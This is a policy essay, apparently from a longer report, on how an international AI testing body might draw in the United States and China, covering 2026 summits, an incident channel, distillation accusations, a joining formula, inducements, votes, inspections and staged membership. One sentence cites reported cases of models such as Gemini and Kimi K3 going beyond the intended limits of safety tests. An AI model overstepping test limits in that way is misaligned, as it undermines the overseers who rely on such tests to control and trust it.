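### What Beijing wants, and where Russia stands

China is building its own organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. None of the aims Xinhua reports would oblige a member to submit a model for testing.

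China also wants the UN to lead. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The Shanghai organisation is outside the UN system, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China is therefore not opposed in principle to international institutions for AI. This gives the founders of a testing body an easier start in Beijing than in Washington, but the difficulty will be agreeing on who writes the rules.

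Chinese officials see American export controls as an attempt to hold their country back. They accuse the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). When Amodei's September essay called for slower development and supported continued chip restrictions, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". A limit on training would meet the same suspicion if it left American companies permanently ahead.

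Russia signed the Shanghai agreement too, and at the Security Council in September its delegate wanted each state to decide on controls for itself. No Russian developer is near the frontier, so Russia would matter to a testing body mainly for its vote. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September Call, which shows that a government can take part in a Chinese-led organisation and still support an independent testing regime.

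### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with moving AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments. But only China had announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* came out.

After US-China talks in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted a move "from opaque to more transparency", while Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their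 first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

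On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be among the least demanding tasks of a testing body. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

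The result Bessent announced after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November concerned weapons instead. He said both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a commitment that one side could try to hold the other to. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

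### The copying accusations

On 8 September, between the two summits, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said this probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports both statements.

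Chinese officials have also defended distillation, describing it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies and the agencies can say who is right, because the evidence would be in private logs of users' queries to the models.

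The quarrel matters more to a testing body than its outcome, because it gives American companies another reason to keep Chinese testers away from unreleased models. Chinese companies worry that a body that asked how they had trained a model might produce evidence for American sanctions. The founders could reduce this fear by barring members from using material from a test in trade cases or sanctions. Washington would dislike giving up such evidence, but without the rule no accused company would hand over its records willingly.

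### When joining is worth it

A state has reason to join when access, information and assurance about its rival are worth more to it than the inspections, exposed secrets and lost freedom cost. The value of assurance depends on what the rival does, so the condition is

*A* + *I* + *q* × *R* > *C* + *S* + *F*

On the left, *A* is the value of access to markets, chips or other benefits, and *I* is the value of information that only members receive. *R* is the value of being able to check on the rival, and *q* is the chance that the rival joins too. On the right, *C* is the cost of inspections, *S* is the harm from exposed secrets, and *F* is the value of the freedom a member gives up.

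Former American officials use part of this reasoning to defend talks with China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they think the talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Those gains belong to *I* and *R* in the formula.

Solving for *q* shows how confident a government has to be that its rival will follow:

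*q* > (*C* + *S* + *F* − *A* − *I*) ÷ *R*

Suppose *A* and *I* are each 10, *R* is 60, *C* is 5, *S* is 20 and *F* is 25. These values are invented, and real governments could hardly estimate most of them, but the example shows which changes matter.

| Case | Chance of the rival joining that makes joining worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Starting values | Above 50% |
| Access is worth 15 more | Above 25% |
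| Sealed tests halve the harm from exposed secrets | Above 33% |
| Both of these | Above 8% |
| Unreliable verification halves the value of assurance | Even certainty only breaks even |

With the starting values, two rivals would each gain 30 if both joined, but a rival that joined alone would lose 30. Neither wants to go first, and if each put the other's chance of joining at 40 percent, both would stay out.

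A conditional signature removes the risk of being inspected while a rival is not. The United States could agree to inspections that begin only when China accepts them too, and China could do the same. The body would meanwhile operate among its other members, so neither country could block it by waiting, as nine states do with the 1996 nuclear test ban.

The body should also send detailed inspection reports only to states that accept inspections themselves. If China joined and the body published full reports on Chinese data centres, the United States would get the assurance those reports provide without accepting a single inspector. Warnings of immediate danger should still go to everybody, even though outsiders would then benefit without accepting inspections.

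### Seven inducements and their problems

The next table lists the likely objections to each design. They are inferences from what the two governments have said and done, because neither has commented on most of these proposals.

| Design | What it changes | Likely objection in Washington | Likely objection in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate needed to sell in members' markets | Raises *A* | Foreigners would regulate American companies | America's friends would write the test |
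| Chips for members | Raises *A* | It would strengthen a rival | The supplier could cut China off again |
| Shared benefits | Raises *A* and *I* | It would give away American technology | The offer is small beside the chip restrictions |
| Equal seats and votes | Lowers *F* | Other countries could outvote the leader | Few, if China helps to write the rules |
| Reciprocal inspections | Raises *R*, but also *C* and *S* | Visitors could steal methods | Visitors could gather evidence for sanctions |
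| Testers from third countries | Lowers *S* | Secrets would pass through weaker hands | Many candidates are American allies |
| Entry by stages | Lowers *C*, *S* and *F* at first | The next stage would bring foreign control | China would start in a lower rank |

**Market access** is a better inducement for China than for the United States. Chinese companies want as many people as possible worldwide to use their cheap open models, and ABC News reports that some American companies already do. Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous", so a certificate that foreign customers trusted would be worth money. Beijing could accept the test more easily if Chinese scientists helped write it and European and Japanese models also had to pass it.

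American companies have large foreign sales to lose, but their government has shown that it will give up such sales for security. The Asia Society describes an order, issued under export control law, that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because adversaries might get round its safeguards. A threat to exclude American models would therefore not sway the administration. Members would do better to accept audits under the White House accord as part of the evidence for a certificate, as long as the auditors also measured dangerous abilities by the common method. An American company could then apply without waiting for its government to join, although the government could still forbid it to share the results.

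**Chips.** The United States has less to offer China here than it did a year or two ago, unless it is willing to include newer chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent says Chinese orders have been few because China is developing its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. If China is already turning down H200s, offering more of them would not persuade it to join.

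Rented computing power would suit a conditional offer better than exported chips, because the owner of a data centre can see how much a customer uses and can end the contract. But on 16 November the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes this as a limit on what several countries may provide. Beijing would also be wary of renting because the supplier can cut off access, which is the same reason Washington might prefer it. Chips remain the strongest inducement in theory, but they are also the one the American government is least likely to offer.

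**Shared benefits.** Financial aid worked well in the ozone treaty. Poorer countries would need a fund to pay for AI tests, though the United States and China would not. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi announced $20 million for APEC cooperation in areas including digital technology. A testing body could offer training, translated tests and computing time for safety research. Having more members would make its certificate more valuable to companies in the United States and China.

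The two powers might want early warnings of software flaws that models discover during tests. But until a flaw is fixed, a warning could also help someone attack the software. The body would therefore have to tell the software's maker first and members only after a repair was ready, which would make the warnings safer but much less useful to members. Lessons from accidents are easier to share. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), lists recent cases in which models went beyond the intended limits of a safety test. These involve both American and Chinese models, including Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so each country could learn from the other's mistakes.

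### Seats and votes

Giving each country one vote sounds fair but would probably keep the United States out. The 29 founders of the Shanghai organisation would outnumber the 24 governments that have signed the September Call or the Paris declaration, even with the United States added to the 24. These groups do not vote as blocs, and Kazakhstan belongs to both, but an American president who already distrusts international bodies would notice that the Shanghai group is larger.

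If votes were instead proportional to computing power, the United States could pass anything that needed a simple majority or even two thirds, and China would have no reason to attend.

The body could use different rules for different decisions. A majority of technical experts could approve test methods, since a method alone obliges nobody to act. New duties, such as allowing inspections of data centres, would bind only the states that agreed to them. This would answer most American complaints about sovereignty while giving China an equal say in the science. Critics could fairly object that such a body cannot impose anything on a great power, though a right to outvote the United States or China would be worth little if the outvoted state then left.

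The founders could also reserve council seats for both countries and leave them empty until they join. The wish for a full voice helped bring France into the Biological Weapons Convention. Reserving the seats would require almost nothing of the founders, and it would make it harder for Beijing to call the body a Western club or for Washington to call it a Chinese one.

### Inspections and neutral testers

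Reciprocal inspections give each rival evidence about the other, which no market or subsidy can provide. But "reciprocal" can mean an equal number of inspections or an equal share of sites inspected. Suppose the United States has 50 large AI data centres and China has ten, roughly in line with their shares of computing power. If each may inspect ten sites a year, American inspectors can see every Chinese site, while Chinese inspectors can see only a fifth of the American ones. If each may inspect a fifth of the other's sites a year, the United States receives ten visits and China two.

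Washington would probably prefer that each country accept the same number of visits, and Beijing that each open the same share of its data centres. Equal shares make more sense if the purpose is to catch cheating, because a hidden training run is equally dangerous in any data centre, American or Chinese. American negotiators would then have to persuade Congress to accept five times as many visits as China. They could make this easier by limiting visits at first to machine counts and sealed tests, so that no visitor saw a training method.

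Inspectors from third countries could make some visits less alarming. The IAEA lets a government object to individual inspectors, and a testing body could do the same, with a limit on refusals so that no government could reject the whole staff. Singapore is an obvious candidate to host the technical work. It belongs to the existing network of testing institutes, has led one of its joint exercises, and trades heavily with both China and the United States. But it signed the September Call, and China may regard a member of that network as part of the American camp. The United States might object to giving Singapore early access to American models, which for a time it refused even to Britain.

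Neutral testers would help little with nuclear dangers, because only the nuclear powers know whether a model's answers are right. According to the Asia Society, America's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have examined Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024.

Each power also needs an agency able to deal with the body, and the Asia Society thinks both lack one. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to evaluate models have little power and the officials in charge lack that knowledge. In the United States, most of the expertise is in CAISI, and officials reportedly told it in June to pause publishing its evaluations. China has several ministries and a new network of experts, but no agency with clear responsibility for judging frontier models. The Asia Society argues that even two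 willing presidents would need somebody to carry out their agreement, though it does not claim that better organisation would overcome mistrust.

### Entry by stages

A state could take on the duties of membership gradually, with the benefits growing at each step.

| Stage | What the state gives | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | A contact office and notice of serious incidents | Alerts, draft tests and a place at meetings |
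| Associate | Results for its released models, by the common method | A say in test methods, and recognition of its certificates |
| Testing member | Sealed tests of models before release or major internal use | Results from other members' unreleased models |
| Full member | A list of large data centres, and inspections | Inspection reports, a council vote and all other benefits |

China entered the nuclear system in similar stages, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty eight years after it joined the IAEA. For AI, the stages would have to last months rather than years.

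States may stay at the first stage, as observers, if what they learn is worth more than what they give up. To prevent this, observer status could expire after a year unless the other members voted to renew it. The most valuable information should also come late, because the prospect of seeing a rival's results makes the testing stage attractive.

Beijing might refuse to begin as an observer in an organisation others designed, so the founders could offer the United States and China associate rank immediately. Washington should find that rank tolerable, since CAISI already works on common methods in the existing network. It would object at the third stage, where foreigners get results on unreleased American models. A conditional signature would be most useful there, because neither country would enter that stage until both did.

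The two governments are already near the observer stage with each other. They have promised to report serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange testing methods. They have not promised other countries either of these.

### Whom to start with

Supporters of a testing body disagree most about which countries to start with. Some would begin with willing countries and add rivals later, while others would begin with a bargain between the United States and China and then extend it to other countries.

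Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first, and Altman's forum would start under American leadership. Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb have in effect begun a third version, without the United States or China. Their strongest argument is that willing states can write tests and learn from mistakes without anyone's permission while the two powers negotiate, which may take years or fail. The last attempt at negotiation achieved very little. American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

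Critics can argue that an organisation's first members shape it permanently. If a club of democracies writes the tests and also restricts chip sales to China, China will see a later invitation to join as a demand for surrender. Amodei accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News quotes him, but the angry reaction in Beijing to the same essay suggests that cooperation will be hard to get after a coalition has formed. The Nordic version is less threatening to China, but its members have little computing power and the United States does not take part.

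The argument for starting with the two powers is that they have most of the world's AI computing power between them, and that countries such as Norway or Singapore cannot give either one the assurance it most wants. The Asia Society hopes that bilateral talks will eventually lay the foundation for a global organisation. It expects one or two years of work towards a layered arrangement, with technical exchanges and a few narrow measures, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, thinks the incident channel could set a precedent for other countries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says such a channel requires the two sides to recognise that they share some weaknesses, but not to trust each other first.

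Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, suggests a more modest first step. She told ABC News that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but that the two presidents could "create political space" by admitting that AI threatens both countries. They have arguably made that admission already.

Opponents of a bilateral start can reasonably cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which grew out of matching American and Soviet drafts and did not provide for inspectors. Two leading AI powers might likewise agree on rules that protect their lead and spare their own laboratories from inspection.

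A bilateral channel also depends heavily on the rest of the relationship. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs could stop it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of a fragile truce. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the new alert system will be used well. He also points out that it excludes private companies, which would usually be the first to know of a problem.

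The argument for letting willing states go first is stronger for tests and incident reports, where they gain nothing by waiting, while the argument for a bilateral agreement is stronger for limits on development, since neither power will slow down without evidence about the other. The two efforts conflict only if the willing states write rules that one power cannot accept, or if the two powers demand that everyone else wait.

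A joint exercise like those of the existing network would help to avoid both. American and Chinese institutes could test the same open-weight model, exchange their scores and logs, and let a third institute repeat the work. Neither government would have to join anything. If their scores differed, the institutes would have a technical problem to solve together. If they could not agree to exchange the logs, the founders of a testing body would learn early that they should plan to work without either country for a long time.
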